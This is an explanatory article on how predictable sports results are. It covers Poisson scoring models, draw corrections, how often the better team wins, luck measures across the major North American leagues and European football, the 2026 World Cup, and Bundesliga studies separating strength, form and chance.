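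Australian football shows the opposite combination, with plenty of scoring but similar teams. A goal is worth six points and a "behind", a lesser score, is worth one. Scarf and colleagues fitted a Poisson match to both kinds of score, using results from 1997 to 2019. They forecast each month's matches from 2007 onward using earlier results, and got 69.9% right. In their final estimates, only two of the other 17 teams, Carlton and Gold Coast, differed from the reference team, Adelaide, by more than twice the standard error.

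That doesn't quite show that the other teams were equal. The estimates gave most weight to recent matches, so they rested on the equivalent of only about 120 matches, too few to detect small differences. Small differences also matter more in a sport with this much scoring. In the fitted model, a team's strength raises its own scoring rate and lowers its opponent's, so a typical gap between two teams makes one team's goal rate about 1.2 times the other's. Over 24 goals, the stronger team would score more than its opponent about 65% of the time and fewer about 28%. The authors describe their forecasts as weak and expect that a forecast ignoring strengths would do nearly as well, but they don't report one. A forecaster who thought all the teams were equal and ignored home advantage would be right only about half the time.

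### When one team's score depends on the other's

In netball, the teams take turns to restart play after a goal, whoever scored it. The team that restarts usually scores, so the two totals tend to rise together. Scarf and colleagues explain why this makes matches more open. Take a 2–1 game and add the same random number of goals to both teams' scores. There are now more goals, but the winner is the same, because the extra goals cancel out. A six-goal match of this kind is as unpredictable as the original three-goal match, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.5. (Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that one score tells you nothing about the other in a straight-line sense.)

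For a contest with 12 goals to be as open as football, the correlation between the two teams' scores would have to be 0.75. By the same formula, it would have to be about 0.97 with 100 goals. Scarf and colleagues put netball's correlation at 0.455 for the best teams, which they say is barely enough to make even a six-goal contest as open as football. They still attribute netball's uncertain results largely to this correlation.

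Baker and colleagues' own results give only limited support to the idea that alternating restarts make outcomes more uncertain. They built a netball model with this feature, the *binomial match*, and fitted it to 364 matches from the UK Superleague. It implied somewhat more uncertainty than the Poisson match, but it fitted the results slightly less well and forecast them no better. In both models, the outcome was nearly certain when the teams were very unequal, so netball matches are open mainly when the teams are close. Baker and colleagues estimated that on neutral ground the strongest team would score 1.8 times as often as the weakest, but the second-best team only 1.04 times as often as the third.

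Football has no alternating restart, and Singh, Scarf and Baker, in *A unified theory for bivariate scores in possessive ball-sports*, recommend the Poisson match for sports where goals are rare. But the two scores are not perfectly independent. The best-known sign is an excess of draws. *Soccer*, which used two decades of Bundesliga results, found 0–0 draws over 20% more common than independent scoring would produce, and one-goal wins correspondingly less common. Independent scoring did account for the number of draws at 3–3 and above.

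Many forecasters use a correction that Dixon and Coles proposed in 1997. It adjusts the probabilities of just four scores and leaves the rest alone. If the home and away teams average λ and μ goals, the multipliers are:

- 0–0: 1 − λμρ
- 1–1: 1 − ρ
- 1–0: 1 + μρ
- 0–1: 1 + λρ

A negative ρ moves probability from the scores 1–0 and 0–1 to 0–0 and 1–1. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) estimates ρ at −0.060. In the game where the teams are expected to score 2 goals and 1 goal, that value multiplies the probability of 0–0 by 1.12 and that of 1–1 by 1.06. The chance of a draw rises from 21.2% to 22.4%, and each team's chance of winning falls by 0.6 percentage points. That could matter to someone betting on draws, but it hardly changes how uncertain the result is.

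The correction doesn't suit every competition. According to *Predicting Qualification Thresholds in the UEFA Champions League and Europa League* (2025), recent Champions League seasons had fewer draws than would be expected if the two teams scored independently.

Researchers also disagree about whether the two teams' goals in a football match are positively or negatively correlated. Maher got a better fit with a correlation of 0.2. But *On the dependence in football match outcomes* (Petretta, Schiavon and Diquigiovanni, 2021) reports a correlation of −0.085 across 9,130 matches in five leading European leagues, and Nolan and colleagues also found a negative correlation in 1,140 Premier League matches. The correlation may be negative because a team that is ahead defends its lead and stops its opponent from scoring.

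Another reason is that the matches involve different teams. Strong teams score a lot and concede little, so goals for and against will be negatively correlated across a league even if they are independent in every match. Nolan and colleagues allowed for attendance and fouls but not for the teams' strengths, so their result could come from this effect alone. Petretta and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Forecasters need to know the dependence between the goals of two particular teams, but a pair of teams meets only twice a season. Combining several seasons doesn't solve this, because the teams change.

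### Extra spread, and the temptation to explain it

Real goal counts have a variance larger than their mean, whereas the two are equal in a Poisson distribution, and they include more high scores than that distribution would give. This is called *over-dispersion*. Skinner and Freeman found it in World Cup matches from 1938 to 2006, in which teams averaged 1.43 goals.

Goals vary more across a league than a single Poisson distribution predicts, and much of the excess comes from mixing unequal teams. Suppose half the teams average one goal a match and the other half two, and every team's goals are exactly Poisson. The overall average is 1.5 goals, but the variance is 1.75, because the difference between the two groups adds 0.25. Maher had pointed out that the negative binomial distribution, which earlier authors preferred, is itself a mixture of Poisson distributions with different averages.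 When *Soccer* allowed for the strengths of the teams, independent Poisson counts matched the actual distribution of goals almost perfectly, up to eight goals for one team. *Prediction Model for the Africa Cup of Nations 2019* (2019) reports that for the most important national teams, models with an extra parameter for the spread were almost the same as the plain Poisson model.

If there is still extra spread after that, it may be because teams play better on some days than on others. Scarf and colleagues show that such variation would weaken the link between scoring and predictability. Suppose each team's scoring rate varies from match to match with a standard deviation of 20% of its average. With three goals a match, this makes almost no difference, because the variance of the goal difference rises only from 3 to about 3.2. With 100 goals, it rises from 100 to about 300, and a team that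 is 10% stronger on average wins 60% of the time instead of 66%. Day-to-day variation therefore matters more in high-scoring sports, where luck in the scoring hides it less.

But Scarf and colleagues also warn that attributing the extra spread to short-term changes in strength may be "over-explaining" noise. A team that always averages 1.5 goals will still score four or more in 6.6% of its matches. If every team were like this, it would happen about 50 times in a Premier League season of 380 matches, with two teams in each, and each time somebody would probably say the team had been in great form.

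*Soccer* tested for form on the day by splitting matches into parts. A team that is unusually good that day should do better than expected in both halves, whereas lucky goals in the first half do not predict how it will do in the second. After subtracting the effect of the teams' ordinary strengths, the variance left over for form was −0.04, give or take 0.06. A true variance cannot be negative, but zero is within the estimate's margin of error. Differences in strength contributed a variance of 0.44 and the randomness of scoring about 3. Day-to-day form could still exist in football, but it would have to be small compared with either.

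## How often the better team wins

A forecaster who knows how strong two teams are can work out how likely each result is. Fans usually reason the other way and take a win as evidence that the winners were the better team. Skinner and Freeman treated a football match as an experiment to find out which team is better, and calculated how often it gives the wrong answer. They define the better team as the one that is stronger on the day and in the circumstances of the match, so home advantage and current form count.

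### A match as an experiment

If teams A and B could replay their match many times in identical conditions, they would average a and b goals. Nobody knows a and b, but for any values of them the Poisson match gives the probability of each score. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, turns this around and gives the probability of each pair of averages after the match:

P(a, b | score) = P(score | a, b) × P(a, b) / P(score)

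P(a, b) is the *prior*, or how likely each pair of averages seemed before kick-off. P(score) only rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Skinner and Freeman began with a flat prior, which makes every pair equally likely. If A won, the probability w that the result is misleading is the total probability of all pairs in which b is larger than a.

If the winners scored n goals and the losers m, then with a flat prior the chance w that the losers were really the better team equals the chance of getting m heads or fewer in n + m + 1 tosses of a fair coin. For a 1–0 win, that means no heads in two tosses, which is 25%. The table gives values of w.

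| Losers' goals | Lost by 1 | Lost by 2 | Lost by 3 | Lost by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 | 31% | 19% | 11% | 6% |
| 2 | 34% | 23% | 14% | 9% |

A 3–0 win gives more than 90% confidence that the better team won, while a 4–1 win gives slightly less than 90%. Skinner and Freeman conclude that a lead of less than three to four goals does not provide 90% confidence, which researchers in quantitative fields often regard as the minimum. Only five of the 64 matches at the 2006 World Cup reached that level.

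The flat prior is unrealistic because it allows for teams that average thousands of goals. Skinner and Freeman also tried a prior based on how much scoring varies between World Cup teams, and the chance of a misleading result went up. This makes sense, because one match can do little to separate two teams that were probably close to begin with. Skinner and Freeman deliberately gave both teams the same prior to find out how much can be inferred from the match alone. Someone who had followed both teams for years would start with different expectations for each, and could be much surer which was better than the score alone would justify.

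In World Cup matches from 1938 to 2006, the chance that the weaker team won averaged 20% when draws were excluded. It was 27% with draws included, because Skinner and Freeman treat penalty shootouts as nearly random. If the best team reaches the last 16, it has to win four matches in a row to take the cup, and its chance of doing so is 0.73⁴, or about 28%. Picking one of the 16 teams at random would choose the best one 6% of the time, so the tournament does much better than a lottery, but the best team still usually fails to win it.

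The 28% is a rough figure because the 73% is an average for the better team in any match. The best team in the tournament probably has a larger advantage than average over most opponents, but, as Skinner and Freeman note, the teams become more evenly matched in later rounds.

Skinner and Freeman also checked their numbers against sets of three teams that had all played one another. If the better team always won, there would be no cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Of the 147 sets without a draw, 17 (12%) were cycles, or *intransitive*. Coin tosses would produce 25%, or about 37 cycles, so the results were clearly not pure chance. If every match has the same chance w of a wrong result, the expected share of cycles is w(1 − w). With w at 20%, that is 16%, or 23.5 cycles, give or take 4.8.

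The actual number is a little lower than expected, but the expected number is probably too high because it uses the same w for every match. The best of three teams should beat the worst more often than it beats the middle one. If w is 25% in the two closer matches and 10% in the most uneven one, the average is still 20%, but only 11% of the sets would be cycles.

### The four big North American leagues

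A single match is weak evidence of which team is better, so Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How Often Does the Best Team Win?*, used betting odds instead of results. A result records only who won, whereas odds give an estimate of each team's chance of winning, such as 75%. They collected the odds for more than 55,000 games between 2006 and 2016 in the National Basketball Association (NBA), the National Football League (NFL, American football), the National Hockey League (NHL, ice hockey) and Major League Baseball (MLB). They first compared the odds with the results and found no sign of bias.

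In their model, the probability p that team i beats team j at home is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θᵢ − θⱼ + home advantage + random error

where θ is a team's strength. An average team has θ = 0, and a team with θ = 1 beats an average team 73% of the time on neutral ground. Strengths drift from week to week and between seasons, and the model usually pulls them back toward the average. An NFL team keeps about 69% of its distance from the average from one season to the next, an NBA or MLB team 62%, and an NHL team 54%. Lopez and colleagues suggest that one reason for this pull is the draft, which tends to give the worst teams the first choice of new players.

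Across randomly picked pairs of teams from the same league, the better team's median calculated chance of winning on neutral ground was 67% in the NBA, 64% in the NFL, 57% in the NHL and 56% in MLB. The better team had more than a 75% chance in about 27% of NBA pairings and 20% of NFL pairings, but in almost no NHL or MLB pairings.

Home advantage widens the differences between the leagues. When two teams are equal, the home team wins 62% of the time in the NBA, 59% in the NFL, 55.5% in the NHL and 54% in MLB. When the better team plays at home, its chance of winning is between 68% and 84% in the middle half of NBA pairings, but only between 57% and 63% in the middle half of MLB pairings.

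Playing more games helps the better team. Lopez and colleagues simulated play-offs of different lengths and found that a 16-team MLB play-off would need series of about 75 games each to favour the strongest teams as much as the NBA's play-offs do.

The model measures strength by the chance of winning, which also depends on how many scores there are in a game, so it can't separate sports with similar teams from sports with few scores. These percentages therefore don't show that baseball teams are more alike in ability than basketball teams. Leaving draws aside, a team that is 10% stronger than its opponent in a Poisson match has a lead of about 0.16 in θ if the match averages three scores and 0.79 if it averages 100.

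"Better" also has a slightly different meaning here, because the odds reflect public information such as injuries and, in baseball, the starting pitcher, who changes from day to day. Lopez and colleagues think the changing pitchers are why their model, which accounts only for the teams, forecast baseball less accurately than the odds did. In the other three leagues it was about as accurate as the odds.

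### Luck in one game and luck in a season

Gilbert and Wells used results instead of odds to measure luck in the same four leagues. In their model, a team's performance in a game is its skill plus a random part with a variance of 1, and the better performance wins. If skill has a variance of σ² across the league, their measure of luck is

ℓ² = 1 / (1 + σ²)

This is the share of the total variance in performance that is due to chance. It is 1 if all the teams are equally skilled, and it approaches 0 as the differences in their skill grow.

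For seasons from 2015 to 2017, this measure of luck averaged 0.69 for the NFL, 0.73 for the NBA, 0.87 for the NHL and 0.90 for MLB. A game between leading chess players scored 0.64, so by this measure an NFL game has only slightly more luck than top-level chess. The comparison reflects the players more than the rules, because the teams and the chess players were all elite.

They also calculated how much knowing one team's identity reduces the uncertainty about its result against a random opponent. By this measure the games are even closer to pure luck, which would score 1. The NFL scores about 0.91 and baseball 0.99, and the order of the leagues is the same.

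Gilbert and Wells ranked the NFL slightly ahead of the NBA as the league with the least luck, while Lopez and colleagues ranked the NBA first. The difference is probably not important, because an NFL season had only 256 games and the margin of error on Gilbert and Wells's estimates for each season was between 0.05 and 0.08 in both leagues. By both methods, hockey and baseball games are the closest to coin tosses.

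Mauboussin, who popularised the paradox of skill, ranked the leagues differently, placing the NFL high in luck. He divided the variance that coin tosses would produce in teams' shares of games won by the actual variance. This measures luck over a whole season, which was only 16 games for an NFL team but 162 for an MLB team.

A rough calculation shows how much season length matters. The team strengths that Lopez and colleagues estimated imply a spread in true win rates, and chance, modelled as coin tosses, adds a spread that shrinks as the season gets longer. Both spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.

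| League | Luck in one game (ℓ²) | Games per team | Spread from strength | Spread from chance | Chance's share of season variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL | 0.69 | 16 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50% |
| NBA | 0.73 | 82 | 14 | 5.5 | 13% |
| NHL | 0.87 | 82 | 6 | 5.5 | 46% |
| MLB | 0.90 | 162 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 43% |

The NFL has the least luck per game but the most per season, with hockey and baseball close behind. Gilbert and Wells prefer the single-game measure for comparing sports because it doesn't depend on the length of the season. They also object that Mauboussin's method ignores the schedule, so a team that faces strong opponents looks worse than it is. His measure is still the natural one for judging how much luck affects a season's standings.

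### Leagues that became less equal

If chance decides matches between equal teams, matches should become easier to forecast as the teams in a league become less equal. *Football is becoming more predictable* (Maimone and Yasseri, 2021) tested this with 87,816 matches from 11 European leagues between 1993/94 and 2018/19. Maimone and Yasseri used the same simple model throughout, so better forecasting methods could not explain any change.

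The model draws a network of recent matches, with an arrow from each loser to the winner. Each team's score depends on the scores of the teams it has beaten, so beating a strong team counts for more. The forecast depends on the difference between the two teams' scores. Maimone and Yasseri measured predictability with the *area under the curve* (AUC). If you pick at random one match that the home team won and one that the home team lost, the AUC is the probability that the model gave the home team a better chance in the match it won. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

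The AUC rose in seven of the 11 leagues and tended toward about 0.75 in all of them. Maimone and Yasseri compared the average of the first ten seasons with that of the last ten and found a statistically significant rise in England, Germany, Portugal and Spain. Any rise elsewhere could have been chance. They write in The Conversation that the model picked 60% of Bundesliga winners in 1993 and 80% in 2019. Home advantage halved over the period, which would normally make matches harder to forecast, so the gap between the teams must have mattered more.

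The Gini coefficient measures inequality between teams. It is 0 if every team has the same number of points and rises as the points become less evenly shared. In the big leagues it went up from 0.12 to 0.20. In every league studied, more unequal seasons were also more predictable, with correlations from 0.41 in Belgium to 0.87 in Spain.

This supports the argument about equals, but the correlations probably overstate the link. In a season when favourites happen to win more often than usual, the model does well and the points spread out, even if the teams are as equal as before. Maimone and Yasseri also left out draws, which are about a quarter of matches and the most typical result between equals. They say the share of draws stayed the same or fell slightly in nearly all the leagues, so including draws probably wouldn't reverse the trend. They attribute the growing inequality to winning teams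 earning more money and buying better players with it, but they didn't test this.

Maimone and Yasseri (2019) reported in *Football is becoming boring*, an earlier version of the study, that their model was slightly less accurate on average than bookmakers' odds. The difference was not statistically significant in most leagues and seasons.

*When Do Sports Leagues Stop Being Competitive?* (Li, Xu and Hu, 2026) accounted for luck in the points table by estimating team strengths from the 9,500 Premier League matches between 1995/96 and 2019/20. The model could treat teams as exactly equal if their results didn't separate them. It then grouped the seasons into eras by the total size of the gaps in strength between teams. The league became more unequal in 2005/06 and stayed that way, except in 2010/11. The leading clubs changed during this time, and Leicester City's surprise title in 2015/16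 came in an unequal season. A close title race can also hide a large gap between the top teams and the rest. In 2011/12, Manchester City and Manchester United both finished with 89 points, 19 ahead of Arsenal in third.

Other researchers see less of a trend in more recent seasons. *Suspense and Surprise in European Football* (2025) covers over 25,000 matches in the top five leagues from 2010/11 to 2023/24. It found that an average match had less suspense than a match between equal teams would have, but that in most leagues the trend gave no urgent reason to intervene. *Competitive balance in the UEFA Champions League group stage* (2024) reports no overall decline between 2003/04 and 2023/24. By the measures based on teams' pre-match ratings, balance got worse until 2014/15 and then improved. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the earlier ones, because a study that starts in 2010/11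 would miss, for example, the shift in England that Li and colleagues found in 2005/06.

Comparing divisions in the same season avoids the problem of changes over time. Forecasters at the University of Reading counted how many results their model had predicted correctly by 2 December of one season:

| Division | Matches | Correct results | Correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier League | 137 | 53% | 13% |
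| Championship (second) | 238 | 41% | 11% |
| League One (third) | 237 | 40% | 5% |
| League Two (fourth) | 237 | 44% | 12% |
| Women's Super League | 49 | 73% | 4% |
| Women's Championship | 48 | 56% | 8% |

The Premier League was more predictable than the three divisions below it by about 11 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.6, so the difference is probably real. The differences among the lower three are too small to be meaningful. The forecasters say they kept changing the model during the season.

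A hit rate is also a crude measure. Always predicting a home win would have been right about 46% of the time over 28 seasons of the English top division. If home teams win about as often in the lower divisions, the model did no better there than this rule. The Women's Super League fits the idea that unequal teams are easier to forecast, because a league with large gaps would have obvious winners but many different scores. But the count doesn't measure the teams' strengths, so it can't confirm that the gaps were the cause.

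### The 2026 World Cup

A World Cup is harder to forecast than a league because one bad match can eliminate the best team. The 2026 men's tournament had 48 teams for the first time, and 32 reached the knockout rounds, so the champions had to win five knockout matches instead of four. By Skinner and Freeman's arithmetic, this would lower the best team's chance of winning the tournament after the group stage from 28% to 21% (0.73⁵). That estimate is probably too low, since the added teams were weak. Joury (2026) simulated the new format and found that the extra round lowers the favourites' chances by only a few percentage points.

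Euronews' *World Cup 2026* (2026) reported on the tournament's opening day that a computer forecast favoured Spain, while former players preferred Argentina. Noone (2026), in *Here's who'll win the World Cup, according to science*, described a forecast by Achim Zeileis and other European statisticians, who combined eight years of international results with bookmakers' odds and player ratings. Spain won most often in their 100,000 simulations of the tournament, followed by England.

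Spain drew 0–0 with Cape Verde at the 2026 World Cup. By 24 June, the data company Opta gave Argentina a 15.5% chance of winning the tournament, France 15.1%, Spain 12.5% and England 9.5% (Российская газета, *Суперкомпьютер назвал фаворитов ЧМ-2026 по футболу*, 2026). All four reached the semi-finals. Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the final with a 106th-minute goal by the substitute Ferran Torres (PBS News, *PHOTOS*, 2026), and England finished third.

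Luck also played a part before the tournament started, because the organisers drew the teams into groups at random from four pots. Guyon (2026), in *Vinicius fortune*, simulated the draw 150,000 times with a student, Thomas Buchholtzer. They ranked the teams from 1 to 48 and measured how tough a group was by subtracting its four ranks from 98, so an average group scores zero and a tough one scores above zero. A team's *luck index* is the probability of landing in a tougher group than the one it got, so it is close to 1 for a very lucky team and close to 0 for a very unlucky one.

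This separates luck from bias in the rules. Turkey qualified late and so was in the pot for weak teams, although its ranking would have put it in the second-strongest pot. This meant it could draw strong teams that it would normally have avoided. It drew a tough group, but its possible groups were tougher on average, so Guyon counts it as lucky. Canada benefited from being in the top pot as a host, and then also had a lucky draw. Switzerland was the luckiest team overall. France and England were among the unluckiest, but both reached the semi-finals. The index covers only the group stage and depends on which ranking is used, so Guyon averaged the results from two rankings.

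The tournament is strong evidence that the teams were not equal. If all 48 had been equally strong, four teams named beforehand would have filled the semi-final places less than once in 20,000 tournaments. Opta's list came out during the group stage, so it reflected a few results, but far too few to explain its accuracy.

Spain's 1–0 win over Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final is weak evidence that Spain was the best team. On the score alone, and with a flat prior, there is a 25% chance that Argentina was the better team in the final. Other evidence favours Spain. ABC7 New York's *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026) describes Spain as dominant in possession and shots, and *Spain is the 2026 World Cup champion* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that Spain beat four of the world's top ten teams and was the first champion to concede only one goal in a tournament. But even a superb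 defence that conceded an average of half a goal per match would concede at most one goal in eight matches only about 9% of the time, so Spain's defence was probably a little lucky as well as excellent.

One tournament also can't show which forecaster was best. If one had given Spain a 16% chance and another 12%, Spain's win would favour the first by only 4 to 3. A different champion wouldn't have shown that the forecasts were wrong either, because a favourite with a 15% chance should fail to win about six times in seven. With a World Cup every four years, such favourites would win only about once every 27 years.

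## Three explanations of why matches are hard to predict

Even good forecasts leave most of the variation in match results unexplained, and people disagree about why. Some think there is a better formula that is either undiscovered or kept secret. Others point to factors that nobody records, such as a striker's sore knee. The rest may be chance. All three explanations could be partly true, so the question is how much of the variation each can account for.

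### What each explanation predicts

A *hidden model* is a rule that would use information recorded before kick-off, such as past results, line-ups and days of rest, to make better forecasts than the public ones. If such a rule exists, the errors in public forecasts should be partly predictable from that information, and someone who knows the rule should be able to beat the bookmakers year after year. The second prediction is hard to check because a gambler with such a rule has good reason not to publish it.

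*Unobserved factors* are things like fitness, morale and tactics that affect the result but that nobody records, or that forecasters learn about too late. A better formula wouldn't help, because the existing data don't include these factors. New data would help, and a club's own staff should forecast its matches better than outsiders can.

In this comparison, *chance* covers only what could not be predicted from any information available before kick-off. Until now, the word has covered everything that someone who knew both teams' strengths could not foresee. A goalkeeper's secret injury is chance in the earlier, wider sense but not in this one.

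Whether the explanation is a hidden model or an unobserved factor, one team would be better placed in a match than its strength suggests. The goals should reflect that advantage even if nobody knows its cause, and goals are public. Researchers can therefore estimate how much the two explanations account for together without identifying the model or the factor.

| Explanation | What would improve forecasts | What should happen in the match |
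|---|---|---|
| Hidden model | A better rule applied to existing data | A team beats its forecast throughout, in a way that old data could explain |
| Unobserved factors | New data | A team beats its forecast for as long as the cause lasts |
| Chance | Nothing available before kick-off | A first-half surprise has no link with the second half |

### Splitting the goal difference

*Soccer*, a 2010 paper by Andreas Heuer, C. Müller and Oliver Rubner of the University of Münster, contains the best-known attempt to measure this. It uses 20 Bundesliga seasons between 1987/88 and 2007/08, which makes 6,120 matches, and splits the goal difference in each match into three parts:

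goal difference = q + f + r

Here q is the goal difference expected from the two teams' strengths over the season and home advantage. The match-specific part, f, covers anything that makes a team better or worse than usual that day, such as injuries, tiredness or weather that suits one side. The random part, r, is the luck that remains when the teams' true scoring rates for that match are known. The three parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add.

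To find the variance of q, Heuer, Müller and Rubner removed home advantage, then multiplied each team's goal difference in one match by its goal difference some number of match days later. They averaged these products over all teams and dates. The luck in one match is unrelated to the luck in the other, so it cancels out, leaving the variance of the teams' strengths, about 0.22. The result was the same for matches a week apart and matches months apart, so strengths stay roughly constant during a season.

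The one exception was at an interval of 17 match days, when teams in an 18-team league meet the same opponent again. The average product was twice as large at that interval, as expected if only the two teams' strengths matter, because the opponent's strength then also counts in both matches. If some teams were especially good at beating particular opponents, the figure should have been more than double, but it was not noticeably so. The researchers also checked whether big favourites win by more than the gap in strength suggests, because weaker teams show them too much respect, or by less, because favourites grow complacent. They found no sign of either.

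The expected goal difference is one team's strength minus the other's, plus home advantage. Each team's strength has a variance of 0.22, so the expected goal difference has a variance of 0.44. If goals follow a Poisson process, the random part of the goal difference, r, has a variance equal to the average number of goals per match, about 3.

### The two-halves test

The remaining explanation is f, a team's form on the day. Heuer, Müller and Rubner measured it by comparing the two halves of each match, since form should last through both halves, while luck should not carry over from one to the other.

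About 45% of goals come in the first half and 55% in the second. Researchers divided each half's goal difference by that half's share of goals to get two estimates of the full-match difference, and subtracted home advantage from each. They multiplied the two estimates and averaged the products over all matches. If a team is half a goal better than usual one day, both estimates include that extra half-goal on average, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the expected product. Luck adds nothing on average, because a lucky first half is as likely to come before a bad second half as before a good one.

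The average product is therefore the variance of everything that lasts through the match, which is strengths plus form on the day. Subtracting the 0.44 for strengths left −0.04 for form, with a standard error of 0.06. To make the estimate more precise, they also divided matches in other ways, such as comparing the first and third quarters with the second and fourth.

They summarise the random, strength and match-specific parts of the variance as roughly 100 : 10 : 1. The last number is only an order of magnitude, because the estimate of the match-specific variance is below zero. Two standard errors above that estimate is 0.08, a standard deviation of 0.28 goals, compared with 0.66 for strength and 1.7 for chance. A factor worth 0.28 goals would matter to a gambler, because it would raise a team's chance of beating an otherwise equal opponent from 38% to about 44%. But even perfect knowledge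 of such factors in every match would raise the predictable share of the variance only from about 13% to 15%.

Klemp, Wunderlich and Memmert (2021), in *In-play forecasting in football using event and positional data*, ran a separate version of the test on 31,912 matches from ten European leagues. They used betting odds instead of season strengths, so their starting point already included public news about injuries and line-ups. They fitted their models to half of the matches and forecast the second-half results of the rest. The odds alone gave a ranked probability score of 0.1992. Adding the half-time goal difference gave 0.1990, an improvement that could easily be due to chance. If teams often had match-day advantages that the betting market had missed, the first half should have revealed some of them.

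Goals are rare, so a team could play much better than usual in the first half without scoring. Klemp and colleagues therefore also looked at 18 other measures, including shots, running distance and control of space, in 50 Bundesliga matches. After they allowed for the pre-match odds, none had a statistically significant link with second-half goals. The highest correlation was 0.19, for passes. With only 50 matches, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study could have missed a useful link.

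Allowing for team strength makes a large difference in studies like this. *Space-Creating versus Dead Possession* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.32 between how efficiently a team uses possession in the first half and its *expected goals* in the second. Expected goals are the number an average team would score from the same shots. The correlation is not adjusted for strength, and good teams tend to do well in both halves, so it is not evidence of form on the day.

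*A big data analysis of Twitter data during premier league matches* (Wunderlich and Memmert, 2021) tested many fans' belief that they can feel a goal coming, using almost 1.8 million tweets about 404 matches. The mood and number of the tweets did not improve forecasts of goals during the match.

Several other popular ideas about morale have failed similar tests. Heuer and Rubner (2012), in *How Does the Past of a Soccer Match Influence Its Future?*, looked at Bundesliga matches that were 1–1 at half-time. Which team had scored first made no difference to the second half, and a goal just before half-time helped the scorers no more than an earlier one. Heuer and Rubner (2008), in *Fitness, chance, and myths*, found no winning streaks beyond what strength explains, and no teams that were especially strong at home after allowing for the general home advantage. They did find that teams that have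 lost four matches in a row do slightly worse afterwards than their strength suggests, but this happens fewer than ten times a season.

### What the two-halves test can miss

Heuer, Müller and Rubner suggest that their estimate came out below zero because matches tend towards draws. Teams react to the score, so the second half can partly reverse the first half's result, which could hide real differences in form.

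The evidence on how teams react to the score is mixed. *Leveraging Minute-by-Minute Soccer Match Event Data to Adjust Team's Offensive Production* (2025) reports that teams attack less as their lead grows. According to *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting*, Maia and colleagues estimated in 2026 that trailing teams score at a 10–20% higher rate. But Heuer and Rubner found in 2012 that for most of a match the score has little effect on which team does better, after accounting for team strength.

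Even a modest reaction would matter. Suppose a team that is behind at half-time scores 15% more in the second half than it otherwise would, or about 0.12 goals. The average half-time lead, counting level matches as zero, is about 0.8 goals. The average product of the two halves' goal differences then falls by about 0.1. Scaled up to full matches, the fall is about 0.4, nearly as large as the whole contribution of strengths.

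A result near zero could therefore mean that form on the day and reactions to the score both have small effects, or that both have large effects that cancel out. The first explanation is simpler, but the test cannot rule out the second. Heuer and Rubner's finding about the score can't either, because their comparison also measures the two effects together.

The test also misses effects that don't last. A team might press hard, dominate the first half and then tire. Its tactics clearly affected the match, but a good first half followed by a bad second half lowers the estimate.

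Fokoué (2026), in *The Goal Attractor*, found signs that teams' attacking rates change within a match, using shots, which are about ten times as common as goals. He counted the shots at each end of the pitch in 1,550 matches. Teams change ends at half-time, so constant differences in strength and a constant home advantage cancel out. The busier end received 59.8% of the shots, compared with the 58.2% expected by chance alone. An excess of this size would arise if each team's attacking rate varied from half to half with a standard deviation of about 28% of its average. The excess remained when he counted only shots taken while the score was level, so losing teams pushing forward does not fully explain it.

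If goals vary in the same way as shots, this would add about 0.15 to the variance of the goal difference, a third as much as team strengths do. Forecasters would find it hard to use, though. Fokoué forecast the number of clear chances each team would have in the second half of Spanish league matches from home advantage and the team's record in other matches. The average error was 1.242, and it rose to 1.249 when he added the team's clear chances and expected goals from the first half.

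A red card in the second half counts as chance in the two-halves test, because it affects only one half. Maia and colleagues estimated that a red card cuts a team's scoring rate by more than 30%. For a team that averages 1.4 goals, a sending-off after an hour would reduce its expected score by about 0.15 goals, not counting any extra goals the opponent scores. A refereeing mistake also counts as chance. Treating these events as chance is mostly reasonable for a forecast made before kick-off, since nobody knows then that the referee will miss a handball in the 80th minute. But if a team has reckless players who often get red cards, the cards are partly a matter of strength, and its results will reflect that.

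### How much of a match is foreseeable

Ten years later, in *From identification of random contributions to determination of the optimum forecast*, Heuer used 12 Bundesliga seasons (2005/06 to 2016/17) to ask how well a forecaster who knew the teams' strengths exactly could do.

He picked n of a team's matches at random, averaged its goal difference over them, and measured how much these averages varied between teams. The variance due to luck shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the differences in strength remain. Plotting the variance of the averages against 1/n should therefore give a straight line. The point where the line reaches 1/n = 0 is the variance for infinitely many matches, when no luck is left. Heuer's points fitted a straight line almost perfectly, and his estimates give

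variance = 0.34 + 3.05/n

| Matches averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of average goal difference | 3.39 | 1.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The 0.34 is the variance of the teams' strengths. The 3.05 includes another 0.34 for the opponents' strengths, which even out over many matches. The remaining 2.71 is the variance in a single match that the teams' average strengths cannot explain. Strengths therefore account for 0.68 of the total variance of 3.39 in a single match, or 20%.

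A 20% share of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.45 between the expected and the actual goal difference, so a perfect forecast of this kind would still be useful. In *Soccer*, the share was only about 13%, because the teams' strengths were less spread out in the earlier seasons. The share depends on the league and the period. If the standard deviation of strengths halved, it would fall from 20% to about 6%. Heuer points out that it is zero for two teams of identical strength.

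Strength also changes a little during a season. Goals are too noisy to show this, so Heuer used the difference in chances for goals. Journalists at the magazine Kicker count these chances by fixed criteria, and there are about 11 per match on average. Over 16 seasons, a team's performances were slightly more alike when the matches were close together, and this extra similarity faded over about four match days. He estimated that a team's strength varies around its season average with a standard deviation of 0.24 goals. Injuries and difficult spells often last longer than a week, which would explain the pattern.

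The drift of both teams together adds about 0.11 to the variance of a match. A forecaster who followed it perfectly could predict 23% of the variance instead of 20%. This drift is hard to reconcile with the 2010 result. A team in good form for a month is in good form in both halves of each match, so the two-halves test should have given about 0.11, which is two and a half standard errors above the estimate of −0.04. The seasons only partly overlap, so form may have varied less in the earlier ones. But reactions to the score could also have caused the mismatch by pushing the 2010 estimate down.

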